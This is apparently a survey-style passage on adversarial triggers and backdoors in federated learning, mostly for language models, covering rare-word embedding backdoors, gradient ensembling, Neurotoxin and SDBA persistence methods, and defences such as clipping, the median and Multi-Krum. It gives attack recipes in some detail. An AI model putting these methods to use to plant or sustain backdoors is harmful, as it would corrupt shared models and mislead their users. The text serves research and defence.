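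None of these attacks used a trigger. Kim and colleagues computed a separate change for every input, and even on Fake News they altered the vector with which BERT summarises an article rather than the article's words. Somebody who sends an article to a victim controls only its words, and there may be no text that produces the altered vector. Adding tokens could also move the vector further than the experiment allowed, though only in directions that real tokens can produce. The zero for Fake News therefore shows how fragile the classifier was to a client with an exact copy of it, but does not predict the success rate of a token trigger.

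### Personalisation and adversarial training

Kim and colleagues then repeated the experiment with adversarial training, in which clients added correctly labelled attacked inputs to their training data. They call the combination of adversarial training and personalisation pFedDef.

| Data | Training, with attacked inputs added | No attack | Insider attack | Outsider attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
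| CIFAR-10 | Federated averaging | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Local | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | Personalised (pFedDef) | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| CelebA | Federated averaging | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| CelebA | Local | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| CelebA | Personalised (pFedDef) | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Fake News | Federated averaging | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Fake News | Local | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
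| Fake News | Personalised (pFedDef) | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

For federated averaging, adversarial training helped far more against outsiders than against insiders. In the most extreme case, Fake News, the outsider's attack no longer reduced accuracy at all, while the insider's attack still reduced it to zero. An operator who tested the defence there with only an outsider's attack would have concluded that it worked perfectly. The insider computes its attack on the model after adversarial training, so it can look for whatever weaknesses remain.

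The combined defence did better against insiders. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under insider attack from 0.30 to 0.48, but ordinary accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.66. On CelebA, it raised accuracy under attack from 0.18 to 0.35 without reducing ordinary accuracy. Kim and colleagues also measured the distance between two clients' decision boundaries in the direction of an attack. For personalised CIFAR-10 models, adversarial training increased the average distance from 4.5 to 32.7, which fits the idea that attacks carry over less well because the models have become more different.

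Adversarial training had a mixed effect on local models. Kim and colleagues write that it made these models less robust on every dataset, but in their own figures for Fake News, accuracy under insider attack rose from 0.23 to 0.48.

In this experiment, the server sends all three component models to every client, so personalisation hides from an insider only the proportions in which a victim combines them. Attackers with different data could also cooperate. When Kim and colleagues averaged the changes computed by up to three such clients, the attacks became more successful against ordinary personalised models, but not against pFedDef.

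Each client can personalise the global model more simply by continuing to train it on its own data after the federated rounds end. On CIFAR-10, this steadily increased accuracy under insider attack, and when combined with adversarial training, it raised that accuracy to levels similar to pFedDef's. After too many extra rounds, the models began to overfit and their ordinary accuracy fell.

### Does different data protect a client?

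If personalisation helps by making models different, clients with unusual data might be safer. In *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) try to prove a connection between clients' data and the success of attacks. They study FedProx, a variant of federated averaging that penalises a client's model for moving far from the global model during local training.

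The argument has three steps. The attacker and the victim start the round with the same weights. If their data has similar proportions of each class, their gradients are similar, so their weights stay close together. And if the loss changes only gradually with the weights, an attacked input that produces a high loss on one model produces a similar loss on the other.

Write $\ell_A$ and $\ell_V$ for the loss of the attacked input on the attacker's and the victim's models, and $p_A(c)$ and $p_V(c)$ for the shares of class $c$ in their data. The proof supports a bound of this form:

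$$|\ell_A - \ell_V| \le \iota\,\eta \left(\sum_{c} |p_V(c) - p_A(c)|\right)\left(\sum_{l=0}^{m-1} b^{\,l}\, G_l\right)$$

Here $\iota$ limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ is the number of local training steps, and $G_l$ is the largest gradient at the step $l$ steps before the last. The factor $b$ describes how much an existing difference between the two models can grow in one step.

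The theorem as Xiong and colleagues print it differs from this in two ways, and both look like mistakes. First, it adds up the class differences before taking the absolute value, which always gives zero because each client's shares add up to one. For example, if the attacker's data is 90% cats and 10% dogs and the victim's is the reverse, the differences are −0.8 and +0.8, which cancel. Taking absolute values first, as the experiments do, gives 1.6. Second, the printed theorem adds the two bracketed sums, but the last line of the proof multiplies them. Together, these apparent mistakes remove the term for the clients' data, so the bound no longer depends on how similar the data is.

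Even the corrected bound makes the demanding assumption that examples of the same class give the same average gradient for both clients. This may not hold for language data, since two clients could have equal shares of positive and negative reviews but write in different languages. The bound can also become very loose. If $b$ is 1.1 and a client takes 100 local steps, the sum multiplies the earliest gradient by about 12,500.

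A more basic problem is that a large upper bound doesn't show that an attack will fail. Suppose an attacked image has a loss of 5 on the attacker's model, and the clients' data is similar enough that the bound limits the difference in loss to 0.5. The victim's loss is then at least 4.5. With ten classes, any loss above 2.3 means that the correct class has a probability below 10%, so some other class must score higher and the attack succeeds. If the clients' data is so different that the bound is 8, the victim's loss could be close to zero, but it could also be 5 or more, so the attack may still succeed.

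The experiments give some support to the weaker claim that attacks tend to transfer less between clients that differ more. Xiong and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, in federations of 10 or 100 clients. Attacks succeeded less often as the distance between the attacker's and victim's weights increased. The rank correlation between the difference in two clients' data and the difference in their losses was above 0.4 on one dataset and above 0.5 on the other. These correlations are moderate, so two clients with very different data could still be vulnerable to each other's attacks.

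Li and colleagues also found that attacks computed on a substitute model carried over less often when clients' data was more varied and when the server averaged more clients per round. But in experiments by Xiong and colleagues, differences in data did not usefully protect undefended models. The next table shows the range of accuracy under four gradient attacks for two network designs, VGG11 and WRN28.

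| Clients' data | Images | Network | Undefended | Adversarial training | Adversarial training and input filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | CIFAR-10 | VGG11 | below 1% | 78.0–84.2% | 79.9–85.4% |
| Similar | CIFAR-10 | WRN28 | below 1% | 78.2–80.9% | 82.5–83.9% |
| Similar | SVHN | VGG11 | below 1% | 42.9–54.1% | 45.6–61.6% |
| Similar | SVHN | WRN28 | below 1% | 54.9–60.4% | 56.5–64.0% |
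| Different | CIFAR-10 | VGG11 | below 1% | 45.1–49.0% | 49.9–53.6% |
| Different | CIFAR-10 | WRN28 | below 1% | 45.7–47.5% | 54.1–56.8% |
| Different | SVHN | VGG11 | below 1% | 27.4–32.9% | 28.5–36.3% |
| Different | SVHN | WRN28 | below 1% | 23.2–25.7% | 25.0–28.8% |

The input filter is Xiong and colleagues' own addition. It breaks each image into components by singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, and learns to weaken the components that attacks exploit. Adding it to adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 1 to 9 percentage points. They did not test it on text, and a list of discrete tokens has no direct equivalent of an image's singular values.

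Defences were weaker when clients held different data. For VGG11 on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training, accuracy under attack fell from around 80% with similar data to below 50% with different data, while accuracy without an attack fell only from 93.5% to 86.1%. Clients with different data also trained for three passes per round instead of one, so the difference in data may not explain the whole drop. Still, the result gives operators little reason to rely on varied data as a defence.

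Adversarial training looks much better in Xiong and colleagues' experiment than it did against Kim and colleagues' insiders, who left the CIFAR-10 model with an accuracy of only 0.30. The two experiments used different networks and different limits on the changes to each image, but the attackers' knowledge may explain part of the gap. Xiong and colleagues' attackers computed their attacks on their own local models, which differed from the victims' models, while Kim and colleagues' insiders had an exact copy of the victims' model because the system used federated averaging. The 0.30 figure therefore seems the better guide wherever clients use the global model unchanged.

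### What a token trigger must survive

A trigger found during federated training must work on unseen inputs, like any universal trigger, and also on the model that victims will actually run, which may come from a later round or include their own personal training. One way to write this goal is

$$\min_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim P_t}\Big[\ell\big(y^*, f_w(s, x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of victims' inputs, $f_w$ is the model with weights $w$, and $P_t$ is the distribution of models that victims may be using, given what the attacker saw in round $t$. The formula combines the ordinary trigger search's average over inputs with an average over models, which Wallace and colleagues used on a small scale when they searched for triggers on two models at once. The combined formula does not come from a published attack.

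The second average can change which trigger is best. Suppose half the victims use the current global model and half use personalised copies. Trigger A succeeds on 90% of inputs with the global model but only 20% with the copies, while trigger B succeeds on 70% with both. An attacker who tests only on the global model will choose A, even though A works 55% of the time overall and B works 70%.

The attacker doesn't know $P_t$, but could approximate it. Copies saved from several rounds would show how the global model changes. The attacker could also fine-tune its copy on different datasets to imitate personalised versions. It can use its own data for the inputs, but that data may not represent well what other clients' users write.

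Evidence from centrally trained models suggests that a trigger can survive some further training. Xu and colleagues searched for triggers on the original RoBERTa-large, using Wikipedia text and no data from the six tasks, and the triggers still worked on the classifiers fine-tuned from that model. The same triggers averaged 49.9% on the RoBERTa classifiers and about 41% on classifiers built from BERT-large, a different pretrained model.

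However, these triggers worked on prompt-based classifiers but not on conventional ones, which have a new output layer. A prompt-based classifier predicts a missing word in a sentence such as "It was a ___ movie", much as the original model did in pretraining. Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned with only 16 or 64 examples per class in their main experiments, and a federation that trains for hundreds of rounds could change the model much more.

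Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, found that adversarial prompts optimised on a pretrained large language model transferred best to fine-tuned versions of that same model. This helps a client who holds a recent ancestor of the victim's model, but it equally helps an outsider who downloads the public model on which the federation is based. But Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested triggers meant to elicit unsafe responses across 13 open models and found that they transferred inconsistently. Some models resisted even triggers optimised directly on them, so having the weights does not ensure that a search will succeed.

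Xiong and colleagues' theorem is of little use for later rounds, because its proof assumes that the attacker and the victim begin local training from the same global model. Xiong and colleagues describe the attacker as a current or former client, but a former client has weights from an earlier round. The bound would then need an extra term for the distance between the two global models, and local training could multiply that distance too.

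### The experiment that is missing

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of found triggers on a federated language model. Jiang and colleagues list jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safety restrictions) and prompt injection among the risks to such models. In *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*, Yoo and Kwak (2022) attacked federated text classifiers, but they planted their trigger during training.

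Researchers could test this directly without unusual resources. They could fine-tune an open language model across several dozen clients, one of which would train honestly and save every model it receives. After a chosen round, that client would search for triggers using only its own data and the saved models. One search would use only the latest model, and another would average over models from several rounds and some imitation personalised models. The researchers would then freeze each trigger and test it on other clients' unseen texts, using the same round's model, models from 10 and 100 rounds later, and the clients' personalised models.

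The test would also need to try random tokens of the same length, to measure how often any interruption changes the answer. It would need to measure each trigger separately, because counting the best of three, as Xu and colleagues did, inflates the figures. Comparison with a model trained centrally on the same combined data would show whether federated training itself makes triggers easier or harder to find.

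The most informative test would compare the client with an outsider who runs the same search, with the same amount of computation, on the public model from which the federation started. If the outsider's trigger succeeded on 40% of texts and the client's on 45%, taking part would have gained the attacker only five percentage points, and hiding the shared weights would do little good. If the figures were 10% and 80%, access to the weights would be the main thing to protect. A third attacker could be given the client's data but not the federated weights, to separate the benefit of the data from that of the model.

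## How can a few participants plant a trigger during training?

A malicious client can plant its own trigger instead of relying on a weakness left by honest training, but the other clients make the backdoor hard to keep in the model. The server averages the malicious client's update with honest ones, which dilutes the backdoor. Honest clients also keep changing the weights in rounds the malicious client misses, and may overwrite the backdoor altogether.

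How much this hurts the attacker depends on which weights it tries to change. Suppose the attacker is one of ten clients in a round and sends +1 to raise one weight. The other nine clients send 0 if the weight belongs to a word that none of their texts contain, but they might each send −0.2 if it belongs to a common word.

| Weight belongs to | Attacker sends | Each of nine honest clients sends | Mean | Median |
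|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rare word | +1 | 0 | +0.1 | 0 |
| A common word | +1 | −0.2 | −0.08 | −0.2 |

With the rare word, the mean moves a tenth of the distance the attacker wants, and the change stays because no other participant alters that weight. With the common word, the mean moves away from the attacker's target even while the attacker is taking part. An attacker who wants to use common words must send much larger updates or take part much more often.

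### Triggers made from rare words

Training a classifier changes a token's embedding only if the token occurs in the training text. Yoo and Kwak therefore chose "cf", "mn" and "bb" as triggers. These tokens hardly ever occur in ordinary prose, so honest clients' updates to their embeddings are close to zero in every round.

In a round it joins, the attacker first trains the model honestly on its own data. It then inserts the trigger words into its texts, gives every text the label it wants, and trains again with all weights frozen except the embeddings of the trigger words:

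$$w_{trg}^{*} = \arg\min_{w_{trg}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\; \ell\big(y^*, f(x'; w_{trg})\big)$$

Here $w_{trg}$ stands for those embeddings, $x'$ is the text $x$ with the trigger words inserted, and $y^*$ is the attacker's label. A search for a found trigger changes the tokens but can only choose among existing embeddings, whereas this attack keeps the tokens and can move their embeddings anywhere. That freedom may explain much of why planted triggers are reliable. In DistilBERT, the model that Yoo and Kwak attacked, three embeddings make up 2,304 of about 66 million weights, and text without the trigger words never uses them.

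The embeddings may survive later rounds unchanged, but the rest of the model does not. An embedding that produces the attacker's label in one round's model may fail in the model ten rounds later. Yoo and Kwak's answer, which they call gradient ensembling, is to treat the rest of the model as one more input that varies. The attacker keeps global models from earlier rounds it joined and averages the gradient for the trigger embeddings over several models, giving the newest the most weight. With three models the average is

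$$\bar{g} = \lambda\, g(W_0) + \lambda(1-\lambda)\, g(W_1) + (1-\lambda)^2\, g(W_2)$$

where $W_0$ is the newest model, $W_2$ the oldest, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the weight falls with age. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Suppose one change to the embedding would reduce the loss by 3 on the newest model but increase it by 2 on both older ones. Its average benefit is 0.5. A change that reduces the loss by 1 on all three models has an average benefit of 1, so the attacker prefers it. The same saved copies could serve a search for found triggers.

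### What a few appearances achieved

Yoo and Kwak simulated 100 clients fine-tuning DistilBERT on two classification tasks, with the server drawing 10 clients per round. 20Newsgroups contains texts on twenty topics, and SST-2 contains film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. On 20Newsgroups, 1% of clients were attackers, and one took part every tenth round over 50 rounds. On SST-2, 0.5% were attackers, and one took part every twentieth round over 100 rounds. Attackers therefore took part only about five times in each run.

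On 20Newsgroups, Yoo and Kwak inserted three trigger words at random positions in the first 30 words of each text. On SST-2, they inserted one trigger word anywhere in the text. The table gives the attack success rate at the end of training. A lower $\alpha$ means the clients' shares of each label differ more.

| Data | $\alpha$ | Rare words only | With gradient ensembling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20Newsgroups | 1 | 91.3% | 98.4% |
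| 20Newsgroups | 5 | 89.6% | 92.4% |
| 20Newsgroups | 10 | 77.2% | 86.9% |
| SST-2 | 5 | 92.8% | 98.2% |
| SST-2 | 10 | 98.2% | 99.1% |

Clean accuracy was almost the same as in runs without an attacker. On 20Newsgroups, the attack succeeded most often with the most uneven data, but SST-2 showed no such pattern. When the attacker trained the whole embedding table instead of three rows, both clean accuracy and attack success fell. Yoo and Kwak infer that the poisoned model had come to rely on the embeddings of other words, which averaging then disturbed.

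Averaging was the main obstacle to planting the backdoor. Before averaging, the attacker's own copy of the model responded to the trigger almost every time, whether the attacker used one trigger word or three, although less reliably when the trigger was further from the start of the text. The attacker's choices mattered more in the global model, where using more trigger words, placing them near the start of the text and keeping them within a narrower range of positions all raised the success rate. These choices also make the trigger easier to notice.

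If plain averaging keeps a tenth of each attacker update, an attacker who aims to close the remaining distance to the target each time would cover only 41% of the original distance after five appearances ($1 - 0.9^5$). Server momentum may have helped the attack. On the two classification tasks it was set to 0.9, which carries nine tenths of each round's step into the next. For a common word, honest updates soon outweigh what is left of the attacker's step. For a rare word nothing opposes it, so a first step of 0.1 is followed by steps of 0.09, 0.081 and so on, and the total approaches 1. Momentum could therefore undo the dilution completely, though Yoo and Kwak did not test its effect.

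Yoo and Kwak also attacked BART, a transformer that turns one text into another, as it learned to write headlines for news stories over 20 rounds. They wanted three rare words near the start of a story to make the model produce a false headline about Barack Obama paying 400 million dollars in restitution. This took more attackers. With 3% of clients, the model reproduced the headline exactly for 63% of triggered stories, and with 5%, for 85%. The sample outputs in the paper all tell the false story but vary the wording, for example by leaving out "court". The word-overlap scores, 0.81 and 0.98 out of 1, are therefore at least as informative as the exact matches.

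Yoo and Kwak do not explain why the headline task needed more attackers. It may be because a whole sentence is harder to plant than a label. Another possible reason is that BART uses the same embeddings to read words and to choose its output. Honest training makes words that never occur less likely as output, which changes their embeddings. If this second reason is correct, using rare words as triggers protects them less from honest training in text generators than in classifiers.

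### Clipping, noise and the median

Several common defences flag updates that are large or that damage the model, and the rare-word attack produces neither. Yoo and Kwak first considered a server that tests each client's model on validation data. This check would have missed the attack because accuracy on clean data did not fall.

The next defense tested was norm clipping, in which the server shrinks any update longer than a set limit. At the tightest limit that left clean accuracy intact, the backdoor worked somewhat less well during training but ended at nearly the same success rate. A tighter limit weakened the attack but also reduced clean accuracy. Adding random noise weakened the attack less. With twice as much noise as the model could tolerate without harm, the trigger still succeeded about 75% of the time.

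The coordinate-wise median worked much better, for the reason shown in the first row of the opening table. When nine honest clients leave a rare word unchanged and one attacker changes it by +1, the median is 0, so the attacker's change disappears. Rare words are protected from overwriting because honest clients don't change them, but for the same reason the median removes the attacker's change. The attack recovered noticeably only when attackers made up 20% of clients. At that share, about one round in 40 includes five or more attackers among its ten clients, which is enough to shift the median.

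Yoo and Kwak's version of the median made 100 rounds of training take four to five times as long, even though they applied it only to the embedding layer. The slowdown may be due more to their implementation than to the median itself. In *BackFed*, a benchmark that runs many federated attacks and defences under common conditions, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured no extra time for the median on a small image classifier, but training with it reduced the classifier's accuracy from 74.8% to 54.1%.

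Neither measured a further drawback of the median for language models. It discards what is learned from rare words, whether they come from an attacker or an honest client. If one hospital in ten uses the name of an unusual drug, the median discards what the model would have learned about the drug from that hospital's data.

The other effective defence was Multi-Krum, which measures the distances between updates and averages only those that are close to others. It stopped the rare-word attack when attackers made up less than 10% of clients. It also cut clean accuracy by about seven percentage points and made training take 1.8 times as long.

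### Other ways to plant a trigger

An attacker who cannot change the training program can still poison the data by running the normal training procedure on texts that contain the trigger and carry the wrong label. Yoo and Kwak found that this worked fairly well on 20Newsgroups when 1% of clients were attackers, unless the server clipped updates. Data poisoning changes weights throughout the model, so its update has a larger norm than one confined to three embeddings, and clipping shrinks the entire update.

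A cruder way to counter dilution is to scale up the update. In the ten-client example, an attacker who wants the mean to move by 1 on a rare word's weight can send +10 instead of +1. If the server clips updates to a length of 2, that +10 becomes +2 and the mean moves by only 0.2. On DistilBERT, scaled updates failed even without clipping, and the model learned neither its intended task nor the backdoor. Yoo and Kwak suspect that transformers do not tolerate such abrupt weight changes well.

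Several attackers can also split the trigger between them. Each trains on one fragment, and at test time they present all the fragments together. When Yoo and Kwak gave each attacker a different trigger word, the backdoor faded between the rounds in which attackers took part. The original experiments on images had assumed that attackers took part every round or two, but when 1% of participants are attackers, the average gap is ten rounds.

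Edge-case attacks mislabel inputs that honest clients seldom have, for example by labelling pictures of one airline's planes as trucks. Like rare-word triggers, they exploit the fact that honest clients have little data to correct what the model learns from the attacker. But they target a narrow group of natural inputs, so they do not necessarily give the attacker a trigger that can be added to any text.

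Results for these methods vary greatly between papers. In *BackFed*, attackers used data poisoning to plant a plain patch of pixels as a trigger in a classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs, and it succeeded 58% of the time with 10% attackers. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), it succeeded 9% of the time with 25% attackers, about the rate expected by chance with ten classes. Much of the difference may be because the attackers in *BackFed* poisoned 20 images in every batch of 64, while those in the 2025 paper poisoned only 5.

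Dao and colleagues therefore kept the conditions the same. On CIFAR-10, 10 of 100 clients were attackers, the server picked 10 clients at random each round, and the attack lasted 300 rounds. The table gives the average success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 images | Mean | Median | Norm clipping | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 58.2% | 59.5% | 48.9% | 12.2% |
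| Split patch | 37.8% | 16.2% | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Edge-case images | 46.6% | 50.7% | 46.8% | 35.4% |
| Optimised patch (A3FL) | 96.9% | 98.9% | 90.0% | 60.5% |
| Generated change (IBA) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The split patch did worse than the whole one and recovered only when all the attackers took part at the same time, as they had in the original experiments. The Multi-Krum results overstate how well that defence works, because Dao and colleagues told the server how many attackers were in each round.

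The median stopped the rare-word attack on DistilBERT but had no effect on the fixed-patch attack on an image classifier. An image classifier has no equivalent of an unused word, so honest clients change nearly every weight. Their changes vary enough that a mildly poisoned update lies well within the spread. Dao and colleagues attribute the median's failure to how subtly the poisoned updates differ from honest ones. The median's success on text was shown only for the rare-word attack, and an attacker who knows that the server uses the median could spread the backdoor over weights that honest clients also change.

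Optimised triggers were the strongest. A3FL adjusts one patch to the current global model, while IBA trains a second network to generate the change to the image. Such optimised changes already succeeded on up to 60% of CIFAR-10 test images before the attackers had poisoned anything, so much of the final success rate comes from weaknesses the model already had rather than from planting. The same measurement would be useful for text, where the attacker could search for trigger words that already partly work and then train their embeddings.

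*BackFed* also tested scaled updates in a separate single-round attack. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 99.4% of the time when the server averaged the updates and never when it clipped them. On text, Dao and colleagues tested only scaled updates, repeated over 200 rounds. They attacked a small recurrent network that predicts the next word of Reddit comments, and ALBERT as a classifier of tweets. For example, the attackers wanted the recurrent network to predict "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria tastes". The success rate stayed above 95% on both models, even for 200 rounds after the attackers stopped. ALBERT's accuracy on clean inputs fell by more than three percentage points when the attack began, then gradually recovered.

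This contradicts Yoo and Kwak's finding that scaled updates failed on DistilBERT. The obvious difference is that 10% of clients were attackers, compared with 1% in Yoo and Kwak's experiments. With 50 or 100 clients per round, about five or ten attackers take part in every round, so they can correct any damage in the next one.

### How to make a backdoor last

An attacker may lose access to training long before anyone uses the finished model, in which case the backdoor's persistence matters as much as its success rate. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda et al., 2022) explains why backdoors fade using a backdoored model that differs from the global model in a single weight. Each honest round may produce an update that pushes the weight back, so the probability that the backdoor survives falls with every round.

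One method extends the rare-word idea from words to weights of any kind. In each round, most of the change from honest training goes to a small number of weights. The attacker estimates which weights these are from the previous round's change to the global model, which it can compute from what the server sends out. It then trains on its poisoned data but leaves those weights unchanged. Avoiding about 1% of the weights is enough. If the attacker avoids too many, it has too few left to learn the backdoor.

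Zhang and colleagues tested this on an LSTM recurrent network that predicts the next word in Reddit comments, with 8,000 simulated clients and 10 taking part in each round. The triggers were openings of sentences about groups of people, and the targets were insults. The server clipped updates throughout. They measured lifespan, which is how many rounds the attack success rate stays above 50% after the attacker leaves.

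| Trigger length | Lifespan of ordinary backdoor | Lifespan with Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 words | 78 rounds | 123 rounds |
| 2 words | 54 rounds | 93 rounds |
| 1 word | 32 rounds | 122 rounds |

The single-word trigger was an ordinary adjective, which many honest clients use. The ordinary backdoor was weakest with this trigger, as the second row of the opening table would predict, and avoiding the weights that honest updates change most helped most here. Neurotoxin thus makes common words usable as triggers, and people type those without any help from the attacker. Added noise changes even the weights that honest updates leave alone. It hurt Neurotoxin more than the ordinary attack, cutting Neurotoxin's lifespan from 70 rounds to 41 and the ordinary attack's from 17 to 13.

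Dao and colleagues report that the published Neurotoxin experiments used the same data to train and test the backdoor, which could make it look more reliable than it would be on new inputs. They also found, on CIFAR-10, that the backdoor's durability depended on whether the attackers shared one dataset. Attackers with different data avoid different weights, so together they change many weights that honest clients use.

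In *SDBA*, Choe, Park and colleagues (2024) selected which layers to attack as well as which individual weights. They planted backdoors in one layer at a time to find the layers that held them best, then confined the attack to those layers. In the LSTM, these were the connections from the input to the hidden state and from one hidden state to the next. With no defence, the ordinary backdoor's success rate took 36 rounds after the attack to fall below 3%, compared with 118 for Neurotoxin and 166 for SDBA.

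In the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the best target was the first of the two layers in each feed-forward block. Choe and colleagues cite research that interprets these layers as a memory, in which the first layer recognises a pattern in the text and the second supplies a response. A trigger and its output fit that description well. When the attack used only these first layers, avoiding the busiest weights no longer helped. The backdoor lasted longest when the attacker avoided none of them, so Neurotoxin's principle does not carry over to every model.

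Switching from the LSTM to GPT-2 affected how long the backdoor lasted more than switching attack methods did. On GPT-2, even the ordinary backdoor kept a success rate above 50% for 355 rounds, compared with 391 for Neurotoxin and 565 for SDBA. Choe and colleagues suggest that a large model has enough parameters for honest participants' updates to leave the backdoor intact. But GPT-2 also started from pretrained weights, while the LSTM was trained from scratch, and they did not separate the effects of size and pretraining. They define lifespan as starting when the attack begins, but elsewhere in the text they measure it from when the attack ends. This inconsistency affects the GPT-2 figures by at most 30 rounds.

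Defences that slow the planting of a backdoor can also slow its removal. On the LSTM, clipping lengthened SDBA's lifespan from 166 to 218 rounds, possibly because the server also clips the honest updates that would overwrite the backdoor. Similarly, in Dao and colleagues' image experiments, a high server learning rate let attackers plant the backdoor quickly but also made it fade quickly, while a low rate slowed both. Clipping combined with Multi-Krum was the hardest defence for attackers to overcome on the LSTM. Neurotoxin never succeeded against it, and SDBA's success rate stayed above 50% for only 13 rounds.

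Choe and colleagues did not try Multi-Krum on GPT-2 because comparing such large updates in every round took too much computation. Federations that send only small adapters would not have this problem, but their attackers have other options, which the next section describes.

Wang and colleagues also used rare words as triggers, in a BERT-style classifier of Yelp reviews. They put the words where a replacement changed the model's output most. One attacker took part in every tenth round for 100 rounds. The attack success rate came close to 100% after the attacker had taken part a few times, and persisted after it left. This supports Yoo and Kwak's result on another dataset and also tests what happens after the attacker leaves, which their main experiments did not. Wang and colleagues tested defences only on images, with 25% attackers, so the defences' success there is little evidence that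 they would work on text.

### How often would an attacker get a turn?

All of this depends on how many clients an attacker can control. If attackers make up a share $\epsilon$ of a large population and the server draws $m$ clients at random per round, the expected number of rounds between their appearances is

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon\, m}$$

as long as a round rarely contains more than one of them. With 10 clients per round, that gives 10 rounds at 1% and 100 rounds at 0.1%. The server also gives each client a weight of $1/m$ when it takes a plain average, so drawing more clients brings attackers in more often but makes each appearance count for less.

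| Attackers' share | Clients per round | Attacker appearances | Weight of one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | Every 10 rounds | 1/10 |
| 0.1% | 10 | Every 100 rounds | 1/10 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | One per round | 1/1,000 |
| 1 client in a million | 1,000 | Every 1,000 rounds | 1/1,000 |

The frequency of the attacker's appearances times the weight of its updates always equals $\epsilon$. For a rare word, nothing undoes the attacker's work between appearances, so its total influence over $T$ rounds is roughly $\epsilon T$ however many clients the server draws. For a common word, the gaps between appearances also matter because honest clients overwrite the backdoor during them.

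This makes the papers on lasting backdoors look less realistic. Zhang and colleagues describe their weakest attacker as poisoning 0.2% of all updates, because it takes part in only 40 of 2,200 rounds. But those 40 rounds seem to be consecutive, and the attacker supplies one in ten updates in each. With random selection, it would have to control about 800 of the 8,000 clients to average one selected client per round. Choe and colleagues also put one attacker among the ten clients in every attacked round. Dao and colleagues do select clients at random, but compromising 10% of the 660,120 clients in their tweet experiment would mean controlling about 66,000 accounts.

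Shejwalkar and colleagues made this criticism of the whole field in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021). According to Yoo and Kwak, the paper showed that simple defences such as clipping easily prevent most untargeted attacks when the share of attackers is realistic. Zhang and colleagues reply that backdoors differ from untargeted attacks. An untargeted attack tries to make the model worse at everything, so it must outweigh honest clients on the weights their updates change most, whereas a backdoor can use weights that those updates change little.

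The reply is sound, but it does not show that a backdoor works with few attackers. Zhang and colleagues' best evidence is a run of 3,000 rounds with 100 clients per round, in which one attacker took part in 150 rounds and so supplied 150 of 300,000 updates, or 1 in 2,000. The backdoor then lasted 154 rounds with Neurotoxin and 56 without. This shows that a weight of 1/100 is enough, but not whether the attack would work if the 150 appearances were spread over all 3,000 rounds, with about 20 honest rounds between them.

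For small shares, Yoo and Kwak lengthened training to 100 rounds on 20Newsgroups and 200 on SST-2, and spaced the attacker's appearances according to the formula. On 20Newsgroups, the attack still worked adequately at 0.3%, or about three appearances. On SST-2, it succeeded more than 90% of the time at 0.1%, or about two appearances, though the backdoor had to persist through around 100 rounds without the attacker in between.

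These figures come from a simulation with only 100 clients, so 0.1% stands for a tenth of a client. Each time the attacker appeared, its update had the weight of one in ten. Yoo and Kwak also made the attacker appear at fixed intervals. With random selection at 0.1%, it would never appear in 13% of 200-round runs ($0.99^{200}$). SST-2 is an easy target because it has only two labels. Yoo and Kwak point out that a real federation may have more than 10,000 participants and that their attacker needs complete control of the training program on its device.

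Most of these methods are therefore hard to use against a federation of phones. If a million phones take part, an attacker would have to compromise a thousand of them to control 0.1%, and a hundred thousand to control the 10% common in the experiments. The rare-word attack is the exception that deserves attention, because its effect accumulates instead of fading, but nobody has tested it with a population and round size like those of a real phone keyboard. An attacker also doesn't have to wait until training ends, because a backdoor that works for a few dozen rounds may already be useful if the operator sends users successive versions of the model.

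The objection about numbers is much weaker when the participants are organisations. If ten hospitals train a model together and one of them is dishonest, or an intruder controls its server, the attacker supplies one of the ten updates in every round. Zhang et al. and Choe et al. simulated almost exactly this situation, although they presented it as a federation of thousands of devices. Such an attacker can also use common words as triggers, because honest clients never train the model for long without the attacker's updates.

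## What changes when a large language model is fine-tuned together?

In most of the attacks described so far, clients trained the model's own weights and the attacker wanted a particular label or next word. In federated instruction tuning, clients keep a large language model fixed and train a small LoRA adapter on pairs of instructions and answers, such as a patient's question and a doctor's reply. The attacker can then aim for a kind of answer, such as a refusal or an advertisement, which the model words differently for each question.

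### Training on answers

Each round works like ordinary federated averaging, except that the clients and server exchange only the adapter. The clients' tasks may differ, as Jiang and colleagues note, so one client may hold translations while another holds questions and answers. An adapter for Llama-2-7B, an open 2023 model with 7 billion weights, takes about 10 MB, according to Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*. The full model takes 14 GB.

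For an instruction $x$ and an answer made of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_n$, the client adjusts the adapter to reduce

$$\ell(x, y) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p\big(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}\big)$$

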